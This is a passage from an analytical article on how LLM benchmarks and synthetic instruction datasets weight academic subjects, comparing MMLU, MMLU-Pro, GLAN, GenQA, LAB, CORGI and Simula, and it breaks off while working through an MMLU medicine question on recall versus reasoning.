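| Six science and engineering disciplines together | 21.6% | 27.0% | 48.9% |

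(The first column is 105 questions short of the full test set, for reasons the paper does not give.)

Removing the easy questions barely changed the effective number, because some large disciplines shrank while others grew. The catch-all discipline "other" fell from 16.8% of the questions to 12.9%, while philosophy and law gained. But the content changed considerably. The filter removed 60% of the business questions and 57% of the history questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions, so the share of mathematics rose by almost half. The remaining history questions were also harder overall than the original set, since at least half of the eight small models had failed each one.

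The final version is much more even than MMLU over the same 14 disciplines, with an effective number of 12.6. Its share of science and engineering (biology, chemistry, computer science, engineering, mathematics and physics) is more than twice MMLU's. All of the new material is in these six disciplines and in business, economics and psychology. Law, health, philosophy, history and "other" contain only questions from MMLU.

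Philosophy shrank most, from 1,248 questions after the first filter to 499. It included moral scenarios, whose options are the four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong" for two actions. These questions are hard to extend to ten options, which may explain the drop.

Whether the final distribution is better depends on the test's purpose. The designers wanted questions that require more reasoning, and they had good reason to look for those in science. But the overall effective number would have risen just as much if they had added the same numbers of questions to other disciplines of the same sizes. Reporting only that a dataset has become more even therefore leaves out which fields gained.

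### Even at one level and uneven at another

The effective number also depends on the level of the subject taxonomy used to compute it. MMLU's effective number is 29.9 out of 57 when computed over subjects, which is quite uneven, but 3.9 out of 4 when computed over supercategories, which is close to perfectly even. Differences in subject size mostly cancel out within the supercategories.

*Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduces GLAN-Test, a dataset with the reverse pattern. It accompanies training data that GPT models generated from a map of subjects. Its 6,300 instructions are spread evenly across 126 disciplines, with 50 in each, but the disciplines are spread unevenly across broader fields. Applied science has 53 of them and natural science only five.

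| Field | Disciplines | Share of GLAN-Test |
|---|---|---|
| Applied science | 53 | 42.1% |
| Humanities | 20 | 15.9% |
| Manufacturing | 16 | 12.7% |
| Services | 15 | 11.9% |
| Social science | 10 | 7.9% |
| Natural science | 5 | 4.0% |
| Formal science | 4 | 3.2% |
| Agriculture | 3 | 2.4% |

The effective number of fields is 4.1 out of 8. Applied science has ten times as many questions as natural science because the taxonomy divides applied science more finely, not because anyone chose that ratio.

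This changes the results on GLAN-Test. GPT-4 graded the answers of several models from 1 to 10, and the model trained on the GLAN data beat WizardLM, a larger model, by an average of 0.19 points. Its lead was 2.32 points in formal science but only 0.08 in applied science. Counting all eight fields equally would raise the average lead to 0.45 points, which is an equally correct average of the same grades.

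A designer usually can't fix this by requiring equal shares at every level. If each of the eight fields got an equal share of the 6,300 instructions, or about 788, each natural science discipline would have about 158 instructions and each applied science discipline about 15. Fields and disciplines can both have equal shares only if every field has the same number of disciplines, which isn't true of any real classification of knowledge.

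### Available questions and equal quotas

If evenness depends on the chosen level, a designer needs some other reason for the shares. The easiest policy is to use whatever questions are available, as MMLU largely did above its minimum of 100 per subject. This discards no questions and gives the most precise score the available questions allow. However, the supply of questions reflects what people have had reason to write and publish. Law schools and bar exams create a large market for practice questions, so a test built this way weights law by the size of that market rather than by how much law should count.

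The material available also depends on the kind of test. Professional law has more questions than any other subject in MMLU, but legal work is almost absent from benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in software. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched the tasks in 43 such benchmarks to US occupations and found that only 0.3% of the examples concerned legal work. Designers can find plenty of multiple-choice questions about law but few realistic legal tasks with answers that a program can check. Law is equally important in both cases, so the difference must come from what was convenient for the designers.

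Equal quotas remove this dependence on supply. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how reliably scores rank models, draws 100 questions at random from each MMLU subject to make the subjects comparable. The effective number of subjects in the resulting 5,700 questions is exactly 57.

This is a sensible choice for comparing subjects, but it leaves out 59% of the test. Reweighting the full set would give every subject the same influence while keeping all the questions. Equal quotas also reproduce every arbitrary choice in the subject list. Physics appears three times in MMLU and engineering once, so physics gets three times the quota, and subjects missing from the list get none.

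Equal quotas in an instruction dataset could also leave a model much better at some subjects than others, because subjects differ in how much there is to learn. In formal logic, a few rules generate many problems, so a hundred examples might cover much of what MMLU tests. The same number would cover very little of world history.

### Choosing questions by difficulty

Designers of newer tests often choose questions by difficulty, because easy ones no longer distinguish between models. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) started with 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 web domains, and basic cleaning left 1.66 million. GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 9, and the designers sampled around a target of level 6 because GPT-4o had placed nearly a third of MMLU's questions below level 4. Further checks reduced the sample to 20,000 questions in 14 fields,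 split equally between a secret test set and a public validation set.

Zhao and colleagues write that they "maintained a balanced distribution of question categories" while sampling. The three largest of the 14 fields in the test set are computer science (13.1%), health (12.2%) and history (11.5%). Together they have 36.8% of the questions, compared with 21.4% if all fields were equal. "Balanced" therefore can't mean equal here, and the paper gives no other definition. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution may slightly affect how models perform.

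The larger objection is that a question's difficulty also depends on the model answering it. Zhao and colleagues relied on the judgment of one model, which may find a question hard because of a gap in its own training. MMLU-Pro relied on what eight small models got wrong. Both sets of questions therefore reflect the weaknesses of particular models in 2024, which a later model may not share.

Difficulty also differs between fields. The models Zhao and colleagues tested did worst in computer science, the largest field in MMLU-CF, so their scores are lower than they would be if the fields were equal in size. This isn't a problem if the test is only meant to rank models, but it is if someone reads a score as the share of general knowledge a model has mastered.

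### Weights from a theory of cognition

Designers can also start from abilities instead of school subjects. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, is also first author of a paper that does this, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each of its ten broad abilities contributes 10% of the total score, and they include mathematics, reading and writing, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed.

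Most of what MMLU covers falls under one of the ten abilities, general knowledge, which has five parts worth 2% each: commonsense, science, social science, history and culture. Mathematics has 10%, five times as much as history. In MMLU, mathematics has 7.6% of the questions and history, including prehistory, has 6.6%. A designer who copied the new weights would produce a very different dataset from one who copied MMLU's, even though the same researcher led both projects.

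The theory provides the list of abilities, but the researchers chose to weight them equally and say they did so to prioritize breadth. Within an ability, some weights are unequal. For example, visual perception gets 4% and spatial scanning gets 1%. *A Definition of AGI* describes its weights as "one of many possible configurations" and recommends reporting the whole profile along with the total.

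*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, finds that the framework's proponents cannot revise its structure to suit themselves, but that they can still choose how to weight the domains and combine the scores, which can affect the verdict. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights in particular because they let speed make up for an inability to retain anything new. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on storing long-term memories earns 9 points for its speed. In Reynolds's view, a generally intelligent system can be slow, but it must be able to store long-term memories.

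This objection applies to adding the scores as well as to the weights, because in any weighted sum a strength in one area can compensate for a weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore recalculates the results with geometric means as well as arithmetic ones. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, so one very low score pulls the result down.

The method involves an arbitrary choice of its own. A single zero would make the entire result zero, so the paper uses a stabilizing value of one millionth. In the original results, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 57% in total and 0% for long-term memory storage. The geometric mean of its ten ability scores is about 15% if one millionth replaces that zero, and about 31% if one thousandth does. The theory gives no basis for choosing one stabilizing value over the other.

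For subject coverage, the theory is mainly useful for showing what MMLU leaves out. Designers can use it to support testing working memory separately from knowledge, but not to decide how much chemistry a dataset should have compared with law.

### Weights from actual use

A designer could also look at what people ask chatbots. Public collections of conversations make this possible, and several studies have used them to check existing benchmarks. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) finds that benchmarks about climate change emphasize science and looking up facts, while users want broader, more practical knowledge and structured explanations. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) finds a similar mismatch across everyday uses and suggests that benchmark designers favor tasks that are easy to score automatically. MMLU's format is hard to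 defend against this criticism, since few people ask a chatbot to choose among four options.

Usage data are useful for weighting instruction datasets because a developer usually wants a model to be good at what its users need. But the data depend on whose conversations are collected. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) matched public chatbot conversations to occupations and found use concentrated in the arts, business, finance, programming, mathematics and particular sciences. Compared with Anthropic's index of conversations with its Claude models, it found relatively less use for education and more for protective services such as policing. A dataset weighted by one of these sources would therefore differ from a dataset weighted by the other, even though both would be "proportional to use".

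Current use is also a poor guide to uses that have yet to develop. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) tried to build tests of work from about 4.5 million public conversations. It used O*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 2,087 detailed work activities. The search found at least 50 suitable requests for only 143 of these activities (6.9%), and the researchers estimate that an exhaustive search would have raised this share to 38.6%.

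They also estimated how much time current models could save on each task. Of the tasks with substantial predicted savings, 79% had little recorded use of Claude. People may not have tried a model for a task because models used to do it badly, or because their employer does not allow it. Weighting tasks by usage would then give that task a small share, and developers would have less reason to improve how models perform on it. Wan and colleagues filled the gaps with artificial requests from workers invented by a model, which improves coverage but makes the data less representative of real use.

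### Weights from employment and economic value

The remaining option is to weight fields by their economic importance. Wang and colleagues judged agent benchmarks by this standard and found the tasks heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which they put at 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and architecture and engineering for 0.7%, although most tasks in these fields involve digital work. Wan and colleagues, citing the same study, give computer and mathematical work 3.5% of jobs and 39.7% of benchmarking effort.

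The study also shows that a collection can cover most activities and still be unbalanced. The 43 benchmarks together touched 35 of the 41 general work activities on O*NET's shorter list, or 85%, but most of the examples were about just two, getting information and working with computers. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) found lower coverage when it assigned 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities. Only 24 activities had any benchmarks, and the 17 with none were physical and managerial.

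OpenAI chose the content of GDPval, a test of professional tasks, by economic value. According to Wan and colleagues, its designers took the nine US sectors that each contribute more than 5% of gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total pay among those that consist mainly of knowledge work. This gave 44 occupations, with 30 tasks each. GDPval therefore combines an outside standard for selecting occupations with equal quotas, so an occupation with a million workers counts as much as one with 100,000.

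Total pay is an objective standard, but it measures what employers spend, not what people need. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmarks neglect personal care as well as management. Weights based on employment would correct both gaps, but weights based on pay would add much less coverage of personal care, where wages are low. Both standards also leave out knowledge that matters outside a job, such as how to read a medical leaflet or judge a politician's claim. MMLU aims to cover what people study, which is closer to this kind of general education, and labor statistics could not provide weights for it.

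The right way to weight subjects depends on the dataset's purpose. An estimate of how AI might affect employment needs weights from the labor market, while a company can reasonably train its model on what its customers ask. Equal quotas are enough for comparing subjects with each other. A claim that any of these datasets is balanced is incomplete until the designer names the level of the taxonomy and the standard used.

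Other people can change a test's subject weights after it is built. MMLU has at least 100 questions in each subject, so anyone with a model's answers can recalculate its score under different weights in a few minutes. But the mixture of subjects in training data shapes what a model can do, so a developer who wants a different balance has to train the model again.

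## Building instruction data from a map of subjects

A developer who has chosen a mixture of subjects still needs the questions and answers. Paying people to write millions of them is slow and expensive, so many developers have one language model, called the teacher, write the data used to train another, called the student.

Teacher models tend to repeat their outputs. In *GenQA*, Chen, Qadri and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro for a random color 1,000 times and got only 33 different colors. They then had the model list 100 colors and print the one at a randomly chosen position, which produced 383 different colors in 1,000 runs. Adding a second list, of 100 variants of the chosen color, raised the number to 782. The model could name hundreds of colors, but a plain request rarely produced any but the most common.

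In Self-Instruct, an earlier method, researchers write a small pool of examples by hand, show a teacher model a few of them at random and ask it for more. *LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024) argues that a random handful amounts to an average of the pool and doesn't point to any particular task, so the teacher mostly writes the kinds of question it produces most readily and few of the others.

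With a subject taxonomy, the developer can vary the subject from one request to the next and count how many questions each subject has so far. A request about soil chemistry is unlikely to return the same question as a request about contract law.

### What the web supplies

Developers can also collect questions that people have already posted online. In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built WebInstruct, a dataset of 10 million question-and-answer pairs from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They started with 100,000 exam problems from educational websites and trained a simple classifier to find similar pages. Language models then extracted questions and answers from 18 million documents, cleaned them up and added explanations where the answers had none.

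Yue and colleagues chose websites with problems from various disciplines because they wanted broad coverage. Even so, 81.69% of the pairs in WebInstruct are about science, a category that includes mathematics. The paper is ambiguous about whether mathematics makes up 68.36% of the science pairs or of the whole dataset, but either way it is more than half of WebInstruct. A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, assigned the subject labels, so the percentages are imprecise, but the imbalance is far too large to be a labeling error. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the humanities may be underrepresented.

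The shares probably reflect what people post. Mathematics problems have definite answers, and students look for worked solutions. A developer could restore some balance by discarding pairs, but reducing science to a third of the dataset, as in MMLU's subject list, would remove more than 7 million of the 10 million pairs. With a teacher model and a map of subjects, the developer can instead ask for more questions on the neglected subjects.

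### From a discipline to a homework question

GLAN (Generalized Instruction-Tuning for Large Language Models), which Li and colleagues introduced together with GLAN-Test, is the most literal use of a subject map. Its only input is a taxonomy, so it needs no sample questions. The rest of the process imitates a school system, in which disciplines are divided into courses, courses into lessons, and lessons lead to homework.

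GPT-4 drafts the taxonomy by listing the fields of human knowledge and capability and dividing them into subfields and disciplines, including vocational ones such as retailing. Human annotators then vote on which entries to keep, and rejecting a field removes everything under it. After the vote, 126 disciplines remained. The later steps involve no people.

An invented question in chemistry shows how those steps work:

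1. GPT-4 takes the role of an expert in teaching chemistry and lists the subjects a student should learn, with a level and subtopics for each. One of them is introductory thermochemistry. GLAN makes this request ten times per discipline, which yields 100 to 200 subjects on average.

2. GPT-4 writes a syllabus for thermochemistry. A syllabus has 10 to 30 class sessions with about five key concepts each. In this one, session 4 is on calorimetry and includes specific heat capacity, while session 7 is on combustion and includes energy per mole.

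3. A program picks one or two sessions at random, and between one and five of their key concepts. Here it picks specific heat capacity and energy per mole.

4. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 receives the syllabus and the chosen concepts and writes a homework question for a student who has reached those sessions. The question might be: "Burning 0.50 g of ethanol warms 200 g of water by 12 °C. How much energy does ethanol release per mole, and why is your result below the published value?"

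5. GPT-3.5 answers in a separate request. The water absorbed about 10.0 kJ and 0.50 g of ethanol is 0.0109 moles, so the result is about 920 kJ per mole. The published value is about 1,370, and much of the missing heat escaped into the surroundings.

The question and its answer become one training pair. Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the answers because it was much faster than GPT-4 and they considered its answers good enough. No person or program checks whether an answer is correct, so the student model is trained on some wrong answers.

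The method can produce so many different questions because it combines concepts. With five concepts per session, there are 31 ways to choose concepts from a single session, but 575 ways to choose two to five concepts that span a given pair of sessions. A course with 20 sessions therefore allows 620 selections from single sessions and about 109,000 from pairs. Li and colleagues use pairs to make the questions harder, since a student has to combine material from different lessons. Pairing sessions is also the part of GLAN most relevant to reasoning, though a question isn't guaranteed to require material from both sessions.

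The map affects how much data each subject and discipline gets. Some subjects appear under several disciplines, as calculus does under physics and mathematics, and Li and colleagues keep the duplicates because repetition may reflect a subject's importance. If every subject gets the same number of questions, a discipline for which GPT-4 lists 200 subjects will have twice as much training data as one with 100. Once a developer notices that a discipline is missing, it is easy to add it to the taxonomy and generate questions for it alone.

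### What GLAN did to MMLU scores

Li and colleagues generated 10 million pairs, removed those that contained questions from the benchmarks they planned to use, and used the rest to train Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that is small by current standards. The training changed the model's scores for MMLU's four subject groups but hardly changed its overall score.

| Group | Mistral 7B | After GLAN | Change |
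|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 52.0% | 60.1% | +8.1 |
| Humanities | 56.5% | 54.9% | −1.6 |
| Social sciences | 73.3% | 71.8% | −1.5 |
| Other | 70.1% | 68.6% | −1.5 |
| All questions | 62.3% | 62.9% | +0.6 |

The student gained about 255 correct answers in STEM and lost about 170 across the other three groups. The overall change of 0.6 points could be chance, but the STEM gain is far too large for that, and the combined loss in the other groups is small but probably real. The overall change also depends on whether questions or subjects are weighted equally. If every subject within a group changed by the same amount, the average with subjects weighted equally would rise by about 1.7 points.

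Li and colleagues suggest that the loss comes from the style of the answers. GPT-3.5 tends to write out its reasoning, and the student model learned to do the same. Written steps help with STEM questions that take several steps to solve. Humanities and social science questions depend more on memory and single-step reasoning, so a chain of thought may introduce errors. A shortage of humanities disciplines can't easily explain the loss, because GLAN's taxonomy has four times as many humanities disciplines as natural science ones.

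Other results fit this explanation. The score rose from 43.4% to 80.8% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and from 10.0% to 32.7% on MATH, which contains competition problems. Li and colleagues also report weaker results on their own test in American history, divinity and radiology, among other disciplines. But the same pattern would appear if the training had failed to add many facts. A 7-billion-parameter model has limited room for them, and GPT-3.5's mistakes would do more harm on questions that require the model to recall a fact. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because GPT-3.5 wrote every answer in the dataset in much the same style.

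### Whether the scoring method explains the gain

The base model and the trained model were probably tested differently. The GLAN model was given no solved examples and wrote out an answer, from which a program extracted the chosen option. According to Li and colleagues, earlier models were mostly scored by the probabilities they gave to the four options. They don't state outright which method they used for the base Mistral 7B. If they used option probabilities, the scoring changed along with the training, and part of the STEM gain could come from letting the model work out its answers in writing. Part of the loss in other subjects could come from the lack of examples or from answers that the program extracted incorrectly.

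Yue and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they also trained Mistral 7B, using WebInstruct, and tested it with solved examples and written reasoning both before and after training. ARC-Challenge, the other test in the table, consists of multiple-choice grade-school science questions.

| Test | Base model, GLAN study | After GLAN | Base model, WebInstruct study | After WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
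| MMLU, STEM only | 52.0% | 60.1% | 50.1% | 62.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.9% | 81.1% | 74.2% | 81.7% |

The two studies' ARC-Challenge scores for the base model differ by 20 points, so most of GLAN's apparent 27-point gain on that test is likely an effect of scoring. On MMLU's STEM questions, the base model did no better with written reasoning than in Li and colleagues' figures, so a change of scoring method alone probably doesn't account for the 8-point rise. Training seems to have improved the student's use of written reasoning in STEM.

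It's much less clear that broad coverage was responsible. WebInstruct's mixture of subjects is very different from GLAN's, with mathematics making up more than half, and it raised the STEM score by more than GLAN did. After further training on public datasets of conversation, code and mathematics, the WebInstruct model scored 63.3% on the whole of MMLU, about the same as GLAN's 62.9%.

The better argument for GLAN's breadth is that GLAN came close to a specialist model in mathematics without any overall loss on MMLU. WizardMath, a version of Mistral 7B specialized in mathematics, scored 83.2% on GSM8K and 33.0% on MATH, slightly above GLAN on both, but its MMLU score of 60.3% was two points below the base model's. GLAN also used about a hundred times as many training pairs as WizardMath, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

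### Other ways to use a subject map

GenQA tests more directly whether covering MMLU's subjects raises an MMLU score. The dataset has about 11 million questions, nearly all written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. 2.4 million of them are on MMLU's topics, an average of about 42,000 for each of the 57 subjects. Another 4.2 million cover a wider range of academic topics.

The prompts apply the method that worked for colors. In one type of prompt for the academic questions, the teacher receives a topic and must list 40 subtopics, state the one at a random position, and write a question that only an expert in that subtopic could answer. The question can't be about the subtopic itself. Without that rule, a request about cultural anthropology tended to produce questions such as who founded cultural anthropology. Chen and colleagues compared each question with its nearest neighbor in samples of 3,000 and found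 that prompts of this kind produced far fewer near-duplicates than a plain request did.

The extra variety did not raise the MMLU score. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 62.01% before training and 61.07% after training on all of GenQA, including its 2.4 million questions on MMLU's own topics. The same model scored 62.05% after training on UltraChat and 61.42% after training on WizardLM, two much smaller datasets that don't follow a subject list. The GenQA model did score highest of the three on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, with 6.91 out of 10, against 6.40 for UltraChat and 6.65 for WizardLM.

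The methods of Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both depend on the knowledge already in the teacher model. LAB (Large-scale Alignment for Chatbots), a method from IBM and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is designed to remove that dependence. Its taxonomy has three branches. The first covers knowledge, organized by document type and then by domain, such as finance or statistics. The second covers foundational skills, such as mathematics and coding. The third covers tasks that combine knowledge and skills, such as writing a company-wide email about the last quarter's results.

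At each leaf of the tree, a person writes one to three examples. The teacher, the open model Mixtral, gets examples from only one leaf at a time, which keeps it from drifting towards the tasks it tends to generate most. For skills, it writes new questions, discards unsuitable ones, answers the rest, and grades each question and answer pair on a three-point scale. For knowledge, it also gets documents on the subject and has to base its answers on them. The developer can therefore cover a specialized field where the teacher's own knowledge is limited, which Sudalairaj and colleagues say isn't possible with GLAN.

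They generated 1.2 million examples, about half on knowledge and half on skills, and trained two models. Merlinite-7B, based on Mistral 7B, scored 64.88% on MMLU, compared with 60.37% for Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. The larger Labradorite-13B, based on Meta's Llama 2, scored 58.89%, below the 60.37% of Orca 2, which was also based on Llama 2 and learned from GPT-4.

These results are encouraging for such a weak teacher, but they don't show that sampling leaf by leaf caused the improvement, because the models compared also differed in their teachers, amounts of data and training procedures. The MMLU scores are also likely to be somewhat inflated, since Sudalairaj and colleagues used MMLU to decide which saved version of the model to keep during the knowledge phase.

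Lee, Cho and Yoo (2023), in *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum*, ran a cleaner experiment on a dataset called CORGI. They took 45 subjects from university catalogs and the Cambridge IGCSE, an international secondary-school curriculum, and had ChatGPT extract 5,600 concepts from the courses. For each concept, ChatGPT wrote questions at three levels: remembering it, understanding it and applying it. Filtering left 66,000 examples. The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B on the same examples in three different orders.

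| Order of the same 66,000 examples | MMLU |
|---|---|
| No training (base model) | 54.99% |
| Random | 54.76% |
| One subject after another | 55.63% |
| All subjects at each level, from remembering to applying | 57.74% |

The subjects and their shares are identical in all three training runs, so neither coverage nor balance can explain the 3-point difference between the best order and the worst. The subject map brought no gain when the examples were in random order, which is how developers usually present instruction data. Vicuna, a version of the same base model trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, scored 56.50% without a subject map.

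Lee and colleagues also filtered for quality by discarding questions for which they could find no relevant passage in Wikipedia, which cut the dataset from 107,000 examples to 66,000. In a separate test on the older Llama 1, training on the smaller dataset led to an MMLU score 1.7 points higher than training on the full one.

### A map of 15,387 disciplines

By 2026, some subject maps had become far more detailed. *Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Tencent that writes whole textbooks for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning in which the model continues to learn from ordinary text. The top three levels of the system's taxonomy come from the Chinese national standard for classifying disciplines. A language model then divided the 2,730 entries on the third level into 12,657 narrower ones. Tao and colleagues count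 the entries on both levels as disciplines.

| Domain | Disciplines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities and social sciences | 4,947 | 32.2% |
| Natural sciences | 4,575 | 29.7% |
| Engineering and technology | 3,994 | 26.0% |
| Medicine | 1,049 | 6.8% |
| Agriculture and life sciences | 822 | 5.3% |

A discipline here can be as narrow as feedforward neural networks. For each one, a model writes 10 to 15 statements, which the system uses to search a large collection of text. The system then clusters the retrieved passages, plans tables of contents for four audiences in four styles, rejects weak plans, and writes each section from several passages. This produces 686,000 books, or about 45 per discipline. The maximum is 48, so the disciplines have nearly equal quotas, and the shares of the five domains follow from the taxonomy's divisions, as in GLAN-Test.

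Tao and colleagues replaced the ordinary books in a training mixture with these textbooks, keeping the total amount of text the same. The average score over 28 benchmarks rose from 54.81 to 55.90, with a particularly large gain on GSM8K, from 82.49% to 88.02%. MMLU fell slightly, from 76.76% to 76.18%, as did SuperGPQA, while MMLU-Pro rose by about half a point. They trained one model per condition, so differences this small may be due to chance. But there is no sign that the model learned more academic knowledge from textbooks based on a map of 15,387 disciplines than from ordinary books.

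The study also has carefully matched controls, but these test how the text is organized rather than which subjects it covers. In one control, the model trained on the same sections as separate documents and averaged 54.88. In another, a teacher rewrote passages from the same search results without planning books, and the average was 54.73. All of these versions cover essentially the same subjects, so the comparison supports writing coherent books but doesn't show whether subject coverage helps.

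### Separating coverage from quantity and quality

A fair test of coverage would keep the teacher, the number of examples and the quality of the answers constant, and change only how widely the examples are spread across subjects. Most of the studies above change several of these at once. Yue and colleagues came somewhat closer to such a test when they trained Mistral 7B on separate parts of WebInstruct.

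| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU, STEM only | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 47.4% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 77.6% |
| Mathematics | 52.9% | 27.3% | 51.6% | 74.1% |
| Science | 54.4% | 23.7% | 58.9% | 83.6% |
| Other subjects | 59.4% | 20.8% | 55.3% | 79.4% |

(The base scores differ from those in the study's main results, so only comparisons within this table are safe.)

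Mathematics pairs helped most with competition mathematics but had almost no effect on scores in the STEM part of MMLU. Pairs from other subjects, such as business and health, raised GSM8K scores more than the mathematics pairs did. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence for diverse training data. It is good evidence that skills carry over between subjects and that mathematics alone is not enough. But the table can't show whether a mixture would beat the best single subject, because none of its four rows is a balanced mixture of the same size, and the parts of WebInstruct differ in size and probably in quality.

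Simula, a system from Google and the Swiss university EPFL, allows a better-controlled test. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A model first lists the ways in which examples can differ, such as topic and format, then expands each into a taxonomy, with a second pass to correct errors. Simula picks a combination of entries from the taxonomies, turns it into one or more detailed prompts, and generates examples from those. Finally, it has a model judge in two separate questions whether each answer is correct and whether it is incorrect, since models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

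Davidson and colleagues tested versions with and without these parts. Their baseline uses only the top level of each taxonomy. A "global" version uses every level, so it covers much more specific topics. A "local" version stays at the top level but writes varied prompts for the same topic and makes half of them more complex. The teacher was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the student was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The researchers compared the versions at equal dataset sizes, up to 512,000 examples, and trained each configuration ten times.

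Deeper coverage on its own had mixed results. It did not beat the baseline on LEXam, a set of law exam questions, and on GSM8K it improved slightly less than the baseline as the dataset grew. It was more useful in cybersecurity. On multiple-choice questions about cyber threats, the local version stopped improving sooner than the versions with deeper coverage. On a task of identifying the type of weakness behind a software flaw, the local version was much worse with small datasets of 4,000 or 16,000 examples. Combining deeper coverage with varied, more complex prompts helped on every dataset at every size.

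The difference may be partly due to how much the student model had already learned. Grade-school arithmetic involves few topics, and pretraining already covers all of them, so adding more topics helps little. Cybersecurity involves many specific threats and weaknesses, and training data that omit some of them leave gaps in what the student learns. If this is right, coverage matters most in subjects with many separate facts. The humanities would then be a good place to look for an effect, although GLAN's results there were the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

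Davidson and colleagues also compared simple and complex examples, drawing both from the same taxonomy entries to keep coverage fixed. With 64,000 examples, students trained on the more complex ones scored 10 points higher on GSM8K. On LEXam, adding more data helped only when the examples were simpler. The teacher answered just 57% of LEXam's questions correctly, so many of its answers to difficult legal questions were probably wrong. Simula's checking step rejected 61% of the legal examples. On a set of MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, the same step rejected only 3% but still made a significant difference to the student's score.

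A map generated by a model can also omit topics. Davidson and colleagues compared Simula's taxonomies with six made by experts. Simula's version of the periodic table was 99% complete, but its list of animal classes included only 46% of the experts' entries. Across the six, it included about three-quarters of the experts' entries on average, compared with about half for a model that wrote the taxonomy in one attempt. Sampling evenly from such a map can't cover the topics it omits. A vote like GLAN's has the same weakness, because annotators voting on which entries to keep will remove bad ones more reliably than they will notice missing ones.

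Each of Simula's experiments stays within one domain, and even the baseline includes every top-level topic. The experiments test how finely to divide a subject, while the argument for copying MMLU's design is about how many subjects to include. To test the effect of the number of subjects, a researcher could draw a million pairs from 10 of GLAN's disciplines, a million from 50 and a million from all 126, train the same student model on each set, and compare the results on disciplines missing from both smaller sets. Scoring every model the same way would avoid the problem in GLAN's own comparison.

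## Telling recall from reasoning in exam questions

The fourth premise of the argument for broad coverage is that success on an MMLU-style test shows reasoning as well as recall. That premise is hard to test because a correct answer looks the same whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

### Definitions

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, describe three ways a model can reach a correct answer. In memorization, it reproduces almost word for word text it has seen, and even a modest change in wording can make it fail. In what they call comprehension, it relies on learned associations between facts, so it still answers correctly when someone rephrases the question. In reasoning, it searches for the answer through intermediate steps, and the result of each step determines what it does next and when it stops.

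Memorization and comprehension are both forms of recall, because the model retrieves an answer instead of working one out. "Comprehension" is an awkward name for the more flexible form, since reasoning about a question also requires understanding it. "Verbatim memory" and "flexible recall" are clearer terms.

Hendrycks and colleagues used an older distinction between declarative knowledge (knowing that something is the case) and procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). They gave GPT-3 the start of a sentence about the order of operations, and it correctly listed parentheses, exponents, multiplication, division, addition and subtraction. But when they gave it (1 + 1) × 2, it answered 3, the result of ignoring the parentheses, instead of 4. They suggest that GPT-3 acquired declarative knowledge more easily than procedural knowledge, which would partly explain its low scores in subjects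 with a lot of calculation.

The two distinctions don't match exactly. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit takes procedural knowledge, but Nwadike and colleagues wouldn't count it as reasoning, because the steps are the same every time and involve no search. It does count under the looser definition in the fourth premise, which doesn't require a search. That definition is fairer to MMLU, because Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that their test requires problem-solving ability, not open-ended search.

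### Three MMLU questions

One question in MMLU's logical fallacies subject asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance". Nwadike and colleagues use this question as an example of one that largely tests memory, since a reader who has never met the term usually can't derive it. The question is mostly recall, but it leaves a little room for inference because MMLU gives four options. A reader who usually couldn't supply the name could still choose it by guessing that a lack of evidence is a kind of ignorance.

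In one high school mathematics question, the solver has to find the sum i + i² + i³ + … + i²⁵⁹, where i is the square root of −1. This takes reasoning unless the solver has seen the question before. A solver who remembers that i² = −1 can work out that the powers repeat in a cycle of four (i, −1, −i, 1) and that each cycle adds up to zero. The 259 terms make 64 full cycles, with i, −1 and −i left over, so the sum is −1.

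A professional medicine question needs both. A surgeon removes a man's thyroid and ties off several bleeding vessels on the left side of his neck. Afterwards the man's blood calcium is low, although albumin, a protein in the blood, is at a normal level. The question asks which damaged vessel caused the findings. A solver might reason as follows:

1. Albumin carries much of the calcium in blood, so a normal albumin level means that the calcium shortage is real.
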